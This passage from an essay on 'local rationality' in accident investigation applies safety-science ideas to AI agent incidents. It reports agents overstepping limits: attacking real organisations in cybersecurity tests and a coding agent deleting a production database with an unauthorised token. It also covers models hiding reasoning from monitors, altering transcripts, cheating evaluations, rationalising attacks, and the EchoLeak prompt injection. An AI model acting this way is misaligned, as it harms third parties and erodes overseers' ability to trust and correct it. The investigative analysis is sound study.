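The principle is also partly an empirical claim, and slips are exceptions to it. When wartime copilots confused the wheel and flap controls, their action made no sense even to them. Cook and Woods avoid this problem by applying their three factors to how people form intentions, since a slip happens after the intention is formed.

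The word "reasonable" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an act made sense to the person who did it, which is a modest claim and true of most deliberate acts. When *Local Rationality* says that people "do reasonable things", it suggests that a competent colleague might have done the same. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second, but supporters of the new view often switch between them.

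#### Evidence against a reconstruction

Although the general principle is hard to refute, evidence can disprove a particular reconstruction. The account of the drug device would be wrong if the device's memory showed a "free flow" message, or if someone had said during the emergency that the drug was still running. Physicians who believed that the device was off should also have looked elsewhere for the cause, and they did. If they had done nothing, an investigator would have needed a different explanation.

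In 1990, Véronique De Keyser and Woods proposed the neutral observer criterion as a test of the stronger claim. The investigator asks practitioners with similar experience what they would have thought or done at each point, without telling them the outcome. If most of them would have checked the bag at once, a competent colleague would not have done what the physicians did, even if it made sense to the physicians. Earlier incidents can also help test the claim. After an Airbus crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, people in the industry pointed to previous flights on which other pilots had confused the automation's modes in similar ways, which suggested a weakness in the design and not just in one crew.

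Simulations can test what was possible in the time available. In 2009 Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed an airliner on the Hudson River after losing both engines. According to *Local Rationality*, simulated flights could return to LaGuardia airport, but crashed once the testers added a realistic 35-second delay for making the decision. If they had still reached the airport with the delay, the case for landing on the river would have been weaker.

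A study of nuclear operators comes closer to testing the theory behind the principle. When a tube bursts in a steam generator, radioactive water leaks into a normally clean part of the plant, and radiation monitors reveal the fault almost at once. If a power cut has disabled those monitors, several other faults also fit the early signs. People with limited attention and knowledge should then take much longer to identify the leak. Woods and colleagues report that experienced crews did take longer, in real and simulated accidents, and that a computer model with similar limits reproduced the pattern. The crew data came first, so the model did not predict anything new. But the researchers had to specify its assumptions about knowledge and attention before each run, a constraint that explanations written after an accident lack.

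Often the record has too little detail to establish why someone acted as they did. Cook and Woods describe an elderly patient who had a heart attack around the time of an operation to remove a blood clot. The anaesthetist thought the patient had too much fluid in his circulation, when he had too little. The anaesthetist could explain the relevant physiology afterwards. He may have misunderstood how the factors combined, been occupied with the patient's low oxygen and high blood pressure, or known the answer but not thought of it at the time. Cook and Woods admit that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. The difference matters because better teaching would help with a misunderstanding but would do little for an overloaded anaesthetist.

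Senior colleagues criticised the anaesthetist's handling of this case harshly, and one said the treatment had "no logic whatsoever". Cook and Woods answer that he had addressed each problem at some point but missed how the problems interacted. His colleagues knew they were reviewing an incident, so their opinion is not a clean neutral observer test, but it is still some evidence against a reconstruction in which his actions made sense. An investigator who dismissed every critical colleague as biased by hindsight would make that reconstruction impossible to refute.

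### Do the new-view programmes make work safer?

Hollnagel's Safety-II is closely related to Dekker's Safety Differently and to a movement called Human and Organizational Performance. Companies and some regulators have adopted these ideas. Cooper mainly objects that nobody has shown that the ideas reduce injuries. He cites a review of 472 publications on resilience engineering, the field behind Safety-II, and says that it reported none that demonstrated an effect on safety performance. A second review, of 46 works on safety management, concluded that quantitative studies of whether the approach works were "entirely missing from the literature".

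Cooper is not neutral, because he works for a safety firm and favours behaviour-based safety, in which workers observe one another and record how often they act safely. But the two reviews are other people's work and do not depend on his preferences.

Some of his further arguments are weaker. He observes that success rates can mislead. About 125 million Americans were at work in 2019 and 5,333 died of injuries, but a 99.9 percent success rate would have meant 125,000 deaths. This is a good reason to keep counting failures, but people can do that while also studying successes. He also points to deep-sea fishing, where captains make their own decisions and keep fishing in worsening conditions, and where fatal incidents halve when formal safety structures are in place. He calls the captains' behaviour resilience engineering in action, but does not show that any of them had adopted a resilience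 engineering programme. The comparison therefore supports formal safety structures more than it counts against Safety-II.

*WHAT SAFETY-II ISN’T*, an article on a safety website, defends the approach as more than "just theory". It says that the approach rests on decades of human factors research and that major organisations and regulators are taking it up. Neither point answers Cooper, because an idea can be well researched and widely adopted without anyone having measured its effect on accident rates. Cooper's own article suggests a more useful reply. He says that the new-view programmes have hardly any methods of their own and rely on established ones, which would make their separate effect hard to detect even if it existed.

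Local rationality can still explain what someone did even if Cooper's criticism is right. The physicians' beliefs about the drug device explain their actions whether or not hospitals that teach Safety-II have fewer accidents. But the criticism does weaken the practical claim that Dekker and his colleagues make for the new view, that looking behind the error is more productive. The best support for that claim is still particular redesigns, such as the wheel and flap controls. A company-wide programme is different from a redesign, and its supporters have yet to show that it works.

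#### Later doubts about human factors

Hollnagel and Dekker have since become critical of human factors itself, arguing in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024) that the field's standard remedies (training, procedures, design and automation) often enlarge the problem they were meant to solve. They think the field treats variation in how people work as a fault to remove, when no system could function without it. Procedures never cover every situation, so people have to fill the gap between the work planners imagine and the work people actually do.

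One example comes from a study of new patient monitors in an operating theatre. The display was unusable until technicians labelled and reset every channel and called up a particular window, so they did this before each operation. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. Another example is the Boeing 737 MAX, on which hidden software pushed the nose down in two fatal accidents. The manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier models needed no extra training, and the pilots did not know the software existed.

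Dekker had earlier presented Paul Fitts as a founder of the new view. In the article, he and Hollnagel say that Fitts's 1951 report is the source of the picture of the worker as a fallible machine, which they consider the field's basic mistake.

These doubts leave local rationality intact. Hollnagel and Dekker still recommend asking workers why it makes sense to do a job their way. But they overstate their case against design. They write that a design inevitably fails to solve its problem and may make it worse, yet the shaped knobs that Chapanis fitted to the wheel and flap controls apparently solved the problem they were designed for. Hollnagel and Dekker's examples are remedies that failed, which cannot show how often remedies succeed. Calling variability an asset also doesn't help a manager decide which variations to allow. The flight engineer's fuel arrangement and the weekend anaesthetist's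 staffing both departed from the standard, and each could have ended badly.

### Explaining an act and answering for it

An action can make sense locally even when the person knowingly breaks a rule. The weekend anaesthetist knew what she was doing and had reasons for it. Many people overlook this and suspect that local rationality abolishes responsibility, because if everyone does what makes sense to them, nobody knowingly breaks a rule or has to answer for the result. Newell's principle concerns whether people use their knowledge to pursue their goals, and the goals can be terrible. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, used his medical knowledge to murder his patients. *Local Rationality* cites him as a warning that conduct that looks sensible can conceal malice, so reviewers have to examine intent rather than presume it was good. The exception that Woods and colleagues make for sabotage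 also requires reviewers to examine intent, because an investigator cannot know whether the exception applies until the inquiry is well under way.

Most hard cases lie between murder and an honest misreading of an alarm. Suppose a nurse skips a double-check because she wants to leave on time, knowing that the patient bears the risk. Her act makes sense given her goal, but the same facts that explain it are grounds for blaming her. Suppose instead that she skips it because no second nurse is on the ward and the patient needs the drug now. An investigator has to find out what she knew, what she wanted and what else she could have done to tell these cases apart. A careful local reconstruction therefore gives a disciplinary panel the facts it needs, and those facts may count against the nurse.

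Asking why an action made sense locally can also show that a rule was impossible to follow well. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the managers of another plant ordered workers to follow written procedures word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Workers would be in the wrong if they departed from a procedure, or if they followed one that turned out to be inadequate. Regulators could fine licensed staff personally. One worker said they coped by "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". Punishing one of them for a violation would have left the rest facing the same contradiction.

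Dekker argues that accountability need not mean punishment. A retributive inquiry is meant to establish who broke which rule and what penalty they deserve. Dekker prefers a restorative inquiry, held to find out who was hurt, what they need and who has an obligation to provide it. The people involved account for what they did by describing it honestly and helping to repair the harm. He argues that the threat of punishment leads people to hide information others need to prevent the next accident.

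This is a real form of accountability, and it would probably be enough for the physicians with the drug device. It works less well for someone who lies about what happened or knowingly takes the same risk again. A hospital may have to stop that person from practising to protect patients, even if it understands the behaviour well. Cooper adds that new-view writers seem to assume that frontline workers will always do what is right for safety, even without procedures, and he doubts that serious accidents would happen if they did. His objection is valid against anyone who takes "it made sense to them" to mean "it was safe".

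Woods and colleagues apply local rationality to designers and managers as well as to operators. If explaining an act were enough to excuse it, we would have to excuse both the weekend anaesthetist and whoever decided that a team of four was enough for the weekend.

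## Can an AI agent's action make sense locally, and how would one find out?

Woods and his colleagues used local rationality mainly to explain people's actions, but they have described a similar pattern in machines. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about literal-minded machines, which act correctly according to their model of the world but cannot detect when the real world differs from it. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) attributes several fatal accidents to such automation, and Woods has since extended the warning to AI agents.

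### A faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

Dekker and Woods's main example is MCAS, the software behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In both accidents the aircraft was flying normally and the sensor reading was wrong. Lowering the nose would have been the right response if the reading had been accurate.

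The rest of the design made this mistake very hard to survive. MCAS relied on a single sensor. It acted twice as strongly as the pilots could, and faster than they could counter with the switches on the control column. It could switch itself off after 10 seconds, but it started again 5 seconds later while the false reading lasted. After the first crash, Boeing advised pilots to recover by turning a wheel by hand. In the second crash, the aircraft was diving too fast for this to work, and the pilots' only other option was to restore electric power to the controls, which also restarted MCAS.

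Dekker and Woods call such automation strong, silent and difficult to direct. It has the authority to act on its own, gives its supervisors little idea of what it is doing or will do next, and leaves them no easy way to stop it or change its course. For an AI agent, these properties depend largely on permissions, monitoring and the controls for interrupting a run.

After the crashes, many people claimed that the automation had not failed, since the software did what its engineers designed it to do. Dekker and Woods reply that this counts only the software as "the automation" and leaves out the sensor, the alerts and the pilots' means of taking over. They are also impatient with people who treat each accident as a basic design failure with a direct engineering solution, such as a second sensor. This is a little unfair, because a second sensor might well have prevented both crashes. Their better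 point is that it would not have helped the next automated system that received a different bad input.

In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, slides for a December talk, Woods (2025) predicts that AI agents will misbehave as people delegate more authority to them, and that the consequences will grow with the agents' capabilities. He points out that the people supervising a machine can also have a false picture of it, and that the world can change without either the people or the machine detecting it. His evidence comes from aviation, where Rayo and colleagues re-analysed 18 incidents and accidents by following what the automation did at each stage. They found that automated systems could overrule crews who were trying to recover, and that one system could hide the misbehaviour of another. Companies that run several agents on the same servers have reason to expect similar problems,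 but these findings are about flight decks, and language models may fail in other ways.

### How an agent differs from a literal-minded machine

MCAS and the physicians with the drug pump both responded appropriately to a false picture of the situation, and an investigator explains both by working out what that picture was. But the physicians wanted to keep a patient alive, while MCAS applied a rule that served its designers' purpose. The physicians could also doubt their picture and kept looking until they found the drug bag, whereas MCAS had no second reading to check against the first.

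A language-model agent is less literal-minded than MCAS because it can say that its picture of the world might be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. One of the three, an internal research model, spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, but later reversed that conclusion and stopped its attack. An agent that expresses such a doubt may or may not act on it.

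Investigators can test the claim that an act made sense given the agent's picture of the world by correcting that picture and rerunning the task. If a false picture led to the act, correcting it should change the act, just as an accurate sensor reading would have kept MCAS inactive. If the agent does the same thing again, the explanation is probably wrong. This test helps to distinguish two explanations of a harmful act: ignorance, where the agent did not know of the harm or the limit, and indifference, where it knew but gave the harm or limit too little weight.

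### Knowledge, attention and goals in an agent

Cook and Woods explained people's decisions by their knowledge, attention and goals. An agent has counterparts to all three, and an investigator can use them without assuming that the agent has experiences or a humanlike mind.

An agent's knowledge comes from its training and from its context window, which is the text the model can take in at one time. Training provides general knowledge up to a certain date, while the context window has to supply the facts of the task. An agent may be able to explain why nobody should delete a customer database but have nothing in its context to show that the database it is working on is one. Training can also mislead an agent. In one incident that Anthropic disclosed, its model Mythos 5 treated the 2026 date on the systems it reached as proof that somebody had staged them. It probably did so because most of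 its training text came from earlier years.

What a model can attend to depends partly on its scaffolding. A long task produces more text than the context window can hold, so the scaffolding may cut off a tool's output or replace earlier work with a summary (called compaction). If the summary leaves out a warning, the model no longer has it. A warning can also remain in the context but be buried under thousands of other lines. An investigator has to distinguish these cases, because the first is a fault in the scaffolding, while the second may also reflect a weakness in the model. Sometimes the information never reaches the model. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that usually consults a customer's order history but gives generic advice whenever a limit on requests blocks its access.

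An agent's goals come from the system prompt, the user's task and whatever its training rewarded, and the first two may conflict. The task can also create pressure. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, acted against real people and organisations. According to Cyber Daily, the institute had misconfigured the task, leaving it with no apparent solution, and thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. It also hadn't told them to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access, because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need that instruction.

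Habits from training are harder to establish. A developer who rewards a model for finishing tasks may also reward shortcuts, and Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning included a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests on its code. But saying that an agent deleted a file because it "wanted to finish the task" explains little if the deletion is the only evidence that it wanted to. Dekker's formula about people is circular in the same way. The investigator needs other evidence, such as runs in which finishing the task conflicts with obeying a limit. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's behaviour and reported in September that it had found no single root cause. It did find similarly biased reasoning during training, but such reasoning did not become more common as training went on.

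### Reconstructing a run

The incident involving Mythos 5 shows how an investigator might reconstruct an agent's point of view. Anthropic gave the model a capture-the-flag exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It found instructions for the company's new developers to install a certain Python package. The package didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry from which most programmers install Python software, so Mythos 5 published a malicious one under that name on the real registry. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

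1. **Write the timeline without the outcome.** A neutral entry would record that the model opened an account with a registry and uploaded a package. "Attacked a security company" would be hindsight, since nothing in the model's context had mentioned that company when it uploaded the package.
2. **List what the context contained at each step.** Mythos 5 began with a statement that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Evidence to the contrary, including genuine security certificates, arrived later.
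3. **Check what the tools returned and what they hid.** The drug pump and the aircraft's sensor gave their users false information. In this case the tools returned accurate results from the real internet, and the false information was in the instructions.
4. **Establish what the permissions allowed.** The internet connection was open, the prompt set no limits on where to search, and Anthropic had turned off its usual cybersecurity safeguards for the test.
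5. **Describe the world in which the act would have been right.** This would be a sealed copy of the internet in which the registry and everyone who used it were part of the exercise. The investigator then looks for facts that do not fit. To open the account, Mythos 5 needed an email address, for which it tried to get a phone number, and it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It would be an odd exercise that required all this.
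6. **Replay the run with one detail changed.** The investigator restarts the model from a chosen point, alters one piece of evidence and sees whether it acts differently.

After the first five steps, ignorance is still a plausible explanation. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then reasoned that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the organisations that had issued the certificates. On this evidence, the model judged the harm correctly, and its only mistake was believing it was in a simulation.

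In replays, Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change meaningfully, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its beliefs about the environment therefore had some influence on its actions, but far less than the ignorance explanation requires.

Another model in the same set of incidents, Opus 4.7, attacked a company that it had correctly recognised as real. The company shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, and the model assumed that attacking it was part of the task. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. A mistaken assumption about authorisation therefore explains much of the behaviour, although the model was still reckless not to check it.

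#### The institute's replays

In AISI's incident, by contrast, the institute had connected its test to the internet on purpose. Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to an outside programmer's project and created fake accounts to press the programmer to accept it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model just before it submitted the change. They gave it a summary of its earlier work, edited to suggest or state that the programmer was a real person with no connection to the test. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions, so the replays could not harm anyone.

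The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly about the programmer and the limits of the test. After about four edits, it said more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits about the facts. They then added an explicit prohibition, a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples.

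These results are strong evidence that ignorance is not the full explanation. The model's behavior also resembles that of the pilots with inert knowledge, who could recite facts they had failed to use in flight. But the replays do not clearly distinguish inert knowledge from indifference, a harsher diagnosis, because a model may go on attacking whether it never uses a fact in its decision or considers the fact but gives it little weight. The edits also left some summaries with contradictory statements about the programmer, so the model had to decide which to accept.

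Replays can fail because the model recognises them as replays. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this experiment because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. In related simulated exercises, it stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. An agent that correctly identifies a simulation may act differently from how it would with a real database.

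#### Neutral observers for a machine

De Keyser and Woods's neutral observer criterion calls for experienced practitioners who do not know the outcome, and it is unclear who should fill that role for an AI agent. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, on the blog Surfing Complexity, a reliability engineer argues that people know how to reason about their colleagues' behaviour, but agents pursue goals in ways no colleague would. A teammate who used a previously unknown software flaw to get past the company's own security would seem unreasonable to everyone else.

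Anthropic used other copies of Mythos 5 as the observers and showed them the tool results from the incident one at a time, without the preceding text. They were much more likely than the original run to interpret the results as signs of a real system, which suggests that the earlier work had biased the original run's interpretation. The comparison is imperfect because the omitted text presumably included the statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original run a reason to expect a simulation.

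### How many replays are enough?

A model can act differently each time it restarts from the same point, because the software usually chooses its next words partly at random. One replay is therefore weak evidence. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 ÷ *p* when *p* is small. For a failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs, that is about 3,000 replays.

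| Replays | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

An investigator who replays a failed run 100 times without seeing the failure again has learned very little, and cannot conclude that the original failure was a one-off. If the failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, a company whose agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day would see it about ten times a day.

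Some failures are far more common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. At that rate, 13 replays would give a 95 percent chance of seeing such an action again. AISI counted 10 such runs out of 122, or 8 percent, but that is an average across several models, so it would be a poor guide to how many replays an investigator needs for any one of them.

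Testing a remedy for a rare failure usually takes more runs than reproducing the failure. If the original failure rate was 1 in 1,000, 3,000 runs with the remedy and no failures are just enough to suggest that the rate has fallen. If the remedy only halves the rate, an investigator would need about 47,000 runs with it and 47,000 without it for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

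Fewer replays are needed if they start later in the run. Suppose that one run in 100 reaches a dangerous situation, such as a failed login with a powerful credential in view, and that the agent does harm in one in ten of those. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000, but 29 replays from the dangerous situation give a 95 percent chance of seeing the harm at least once. These replays show what the agent does in that situation, but not how it got there. For the same reason, the finding that Mythos 5 attacked in every sample does not mean that it attacks in every cybersecurity test, because the researchers started it at a point where it was about to attack.

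A single good outcome can be as misleading as a single bad one. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the internal research model had stopped when it recognised that its target was real. In September, Anthropic reported that this may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack in replays.

### What logs, reasoning and confessions can establish

Logs are the best evidence of what an agent did and what its context contained at the time. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping separate records for the model and for each part of the scaffolding, so that an investigator can see, for example, whether the scaffolding removed a warning that a tool had returned. Where the logs are stored also matters, because an agent may try to alter them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents in the Hugging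 Face incident of July 2026 researched ways to alter their own transcripts.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, in what is called a chain of thought. It is the closest thing an investigator has to a cockpit voice recording, and unlike an interview, it was produced before the outcome. Järviniemi and colleagues relied on it heavily and say they could not have understood their incident without it. But a model can act on considerations that it does not write down. In the replays where models attacked, they explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 percent of cases, depending on the model. In the remaining cases, the model may never have considered the harm, or it may have considered it without writing about it.

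This gap may be widening. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examined how advances in AI could weaken incident investigation as well as live monitoring. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the results. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

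The second finding concerns models that were following an instruction, and the institute has no figures for how often they omit things in ordinary use. Even so, the results mean an investigator can infer less from a missing thought. When a model had to write out anything difficult, a thought's absence from its written reasoning was reasonable evidence that the thought had played no part. That evidence is weaker if the model can do 40 minutes' worth of a student's work without writing it out.

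#### Asking the agent why

After an accident, people often ask the agent to explain itself, and the answer can read like a confession. The agent that deleted data at PocketOS produced a well-known example. Such an explanation is weaker evidence than the chain of thought because the model writes it from a transcript that now includes the damage and usually the user's anger. Hindsight bias distorts people's memories, but a model may not be recalling anything, and may only be composing a plausible explanation from the transcript, as an outsider could.

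The replays in the two investigations provide some evidence on how far to trust such answers:

- In Järviniemi and colleagues' experiment, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording. When the researchers asked only whether the programmer was real, the gap was clear in three models.
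- When models argued that the programmer was simulated, they often used invalid reasons. One was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which a human programmer might equally well have. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers identified supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to go on.
- In the related simulated exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its own conduct in 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it about the purpose of the exercise, 45 percent of its answers identified such a test.
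- Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

The 45 percent figure is a particular problem for anyone who relies on confessions, because the answer alone cannot show whether the idea arose during the run and went unrecorded or first arose in response to the question. Most of this evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises and from one unusually troublesome model, so the gap may differ in size for an agent that organizes folders or answers customers' questions.

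Anthropic's reports show how an explanation that relies on the agent's word can go wrong. In July it wrote that its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated. Two months later it said that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based solely on the model's own statements. By then it had run the replays and examined the models' internal activity, which weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state. In July, Anthropic had accepted the first set of beliefs that would make the act sensible, which is the mistake that local rationality makes easy.

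An agent's confession can still give an investigator leads. If the agent writes that it ignored an instruction, the investigator can check whether that instruction was in its context. If it writes that it guessed which server a command would affect, the log should show whether it looked anything up. The investigator can then use replays to test whether the instruction or the missing fact made a difference to what the agent did. An investigator would treat a tired nurse's statement much the same way, except that the nurse might remember something no record contains.

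### Do "cognitive errors" bring back the old view?

Ezell and colleagues' framework matches possible causes of an agent's failure with the records that would help identify them. It covers most of what the reconstruction needs.

| Group of causes | What can go wrong | Records that help most |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | The system prompt, logs from the scaffolding, a list of changes for each version |
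| Contextual factors | Vague or conflicting tasks; missing, false or malicious information; faulty tools | The user's request, the pages and files the agent read, the tools' errors and their state before and after |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

A replay also requires the same version of the model, its settings and sometimes the scaffolding code. Companies may have deleted some of this. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered agreements to store nothing for approved customers. These arrangements protect privacy but can make an investigation impossible.

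The third group looks most like the old view. Its entries include "insufficient consideration of alternative courses of action" and "failure to notice/allocate attention to relevant information". Dekker would probably object to these as he did to "poor decisions" in the aviation scheme, because investigators usually identify the neglected alternative in hindsight.

Ezell and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They use cognitive errors as a source of hypotheses, without implying that the model has a human-like mind. They also hold that these errors arise from the other two groups of causes. For a language model this is close to true by definition, because everything a model does, apart from chance, depends on its training and its input, and somebody chose or supplied both. The claim gives investigators a reason not to treat the model as the final explanation, but it doesn't help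 them decide whether the training or the input made the difference in a particular case. Replaying the case with the same model and a changed input can help.

The categories are more useful across many incidents. Some models refuse a harmful request in plain text but comply when the user encodes it in base64, and models that solve a problem in English may fail at it in another language. Ezell and colleagues group both as failures of understanding, in which a model treats equivalent requests differently because they look different. Fitts and Jones used their error categories similarly.

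EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Ezell and colleagues say that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The first possibility is ignorance and the second is closer to indifference, but both count as cognitive errors, so that label can hide the distinction that matters most. Finding out which one happened would require the logs and the model's reasoning, which Microsoft has not published.

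The framework also covers the agent's setup incompletely. In the body of their paper, Ezell and colleagues warn that an agent may have more access to tools than its task requires. The detailed checklist at the end has entries for tools that are unavailable, faulty, hard to monitor or open to attack, but none for tools that are too powerful or for missing backups. An investigator who used only the checklist could record that an agent misjudged a deletion, but would find no entry for the credential that allowed it or for the lack of a backup.

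## What do two cases of deleted data look like from the agent's side?

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental businesses manage reservations, payments and vehicles. A credential with excessive permissions and unreliable backups both contributed to the incident. The company's founder and its infrastructure provider each published an account within days. Together, the accounts give enough detail to explain the deletion both as a failure of the agent's judgment and as a failure of its setup.

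### Nine seconds, then two days

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, it was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes before they reach production, the system customers use. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the infrastructure provider Railway. This required an API token, which works like a password for programs that send commands to a service. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent a single deletion command. Nine seconds later, PocketOS had lost its production database and, as far as Crane could tell, its recent backups.

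Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, but when customers came to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

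The data was eventually recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces one dated Monday 27 April. Time zones may explain the difference. Crane and Cooper agree that the restoration took about 30 minutes once Cooper stepped in. Most of the two days was therefore spent finding out that recovery was possible, even though Cooper had replied to Crane's alert by Saturday.

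### The agent's judgment

An investigator who held the old view could stop at the first account, which is based only on what the agent did and what it wrote afterwards. The agent met a problem it could have reported to Crane. Instead, it chose to delete a volume without finding out what it contained, using a credential that nobody had given it for the task. When Crane asked why, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not verified this or read Railway's documentation, and should have asked first. "I violated every principle I was given", it wrote. Crane adds that PocketOS was paying for the most expensive model available and had given it explicit safety rules, so a poor model or careless instructions would not explain the failure.

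The confession is weak evidence about the run, since the model wrote it after the damage, and it also overstates the case against the agent. The one rule it quotes at length forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks the history of a project's code, and deleting a volume through Railway's API is not a git command. The agent applied the rule by analogy, reasoning that losing a volume is far worse than anything the rule mentions. The analogy is good, but the agent needed it because the rule's wording did not cover the deletion. The agent also quotes an order never to guess, which it evidently did break, but a model can follow that order only if it recognises when it is guessing.

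Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and cites an earlier case as support. In December 2025 a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in the mode that is supposed to stop an agent from acting until the user approves its plan. The model didn't follow the user's instruction, and the scaffolding failed to block the commands.

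Crane and Railway both published the command, and both report that nobody had asked the agent to delete the database. These two facts don't depend on the confession, and they are enough to establish that the agent took a drastic step on its own initiative. Crane also called the incident a failure of Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and put off the question of how responsible the model was.

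### The setup

Railway's account came out on the Tuesday. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* mentions the AI in its title, but much of his explanation is about Railway's own product.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, and he says he would never have stored it if he had known it could also delete production data. It was an account-wide token, the broadest kind, which gives access to everything a customer has on Railway. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice of token obvious, and that "the path of least resistance" led to more access than the work required.

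The interface seemed to make the mistake permanent. A person who deletes a volume on Railway's dashboard has 48 hours to undo it. Railway had not extended that delay to the older API route the agent used, which deleted the volume immediately and offered no undo. The deletion then cascaded to the backups, which appeared to be unavailable when Crane needed them.

An investigator reconstructing the agent's view would see that the command identifies the volume by a string of letters and digits and does not contain the word "production". Railway's API carried it out as it would have for any program with a valid token. Deleting the volume would have done little harm if it had belonged only to staging, or if the API had allowed two days to reverse the deletion, as the dashboard did. It would not have been foolish to expect either. Crane misunderstood the same system when he stored the token, and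 local rationality explains his decision well, because he thought the credential was nearly harmless.

This account explains much better than the first why one command could do so much damage and why PocketOS could not quickly reverse it.

### Backups and tokens: where Crane and Railway disagree

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree most sharply about the backups. Crane wrote on the Saturday that Railway keeps a volume's backups in the volume itself, and quoted its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". He argued that a copy deleted along with the original protects against very little and should not be called a backup. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site, whether or not the customer has set up backups, and that the agent's command made the backups *look* unavailable in the dashboard.

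Each of them seems to be partly right. The recovery shows that at least one good copy survived, so Crane was wrong to say that three months of reservations were gone. But Abdelwahab writes that Railway has fixed the problem by delaying the deletion of backups, which would be an odd fix if the command had only changed what the dashboard displayed. Neither he nor Cooper specifies which copy Railway restored. The distinction hardly mattered to Crane that weekend, because he could not use a backup he could not see and Railway would not confirm.

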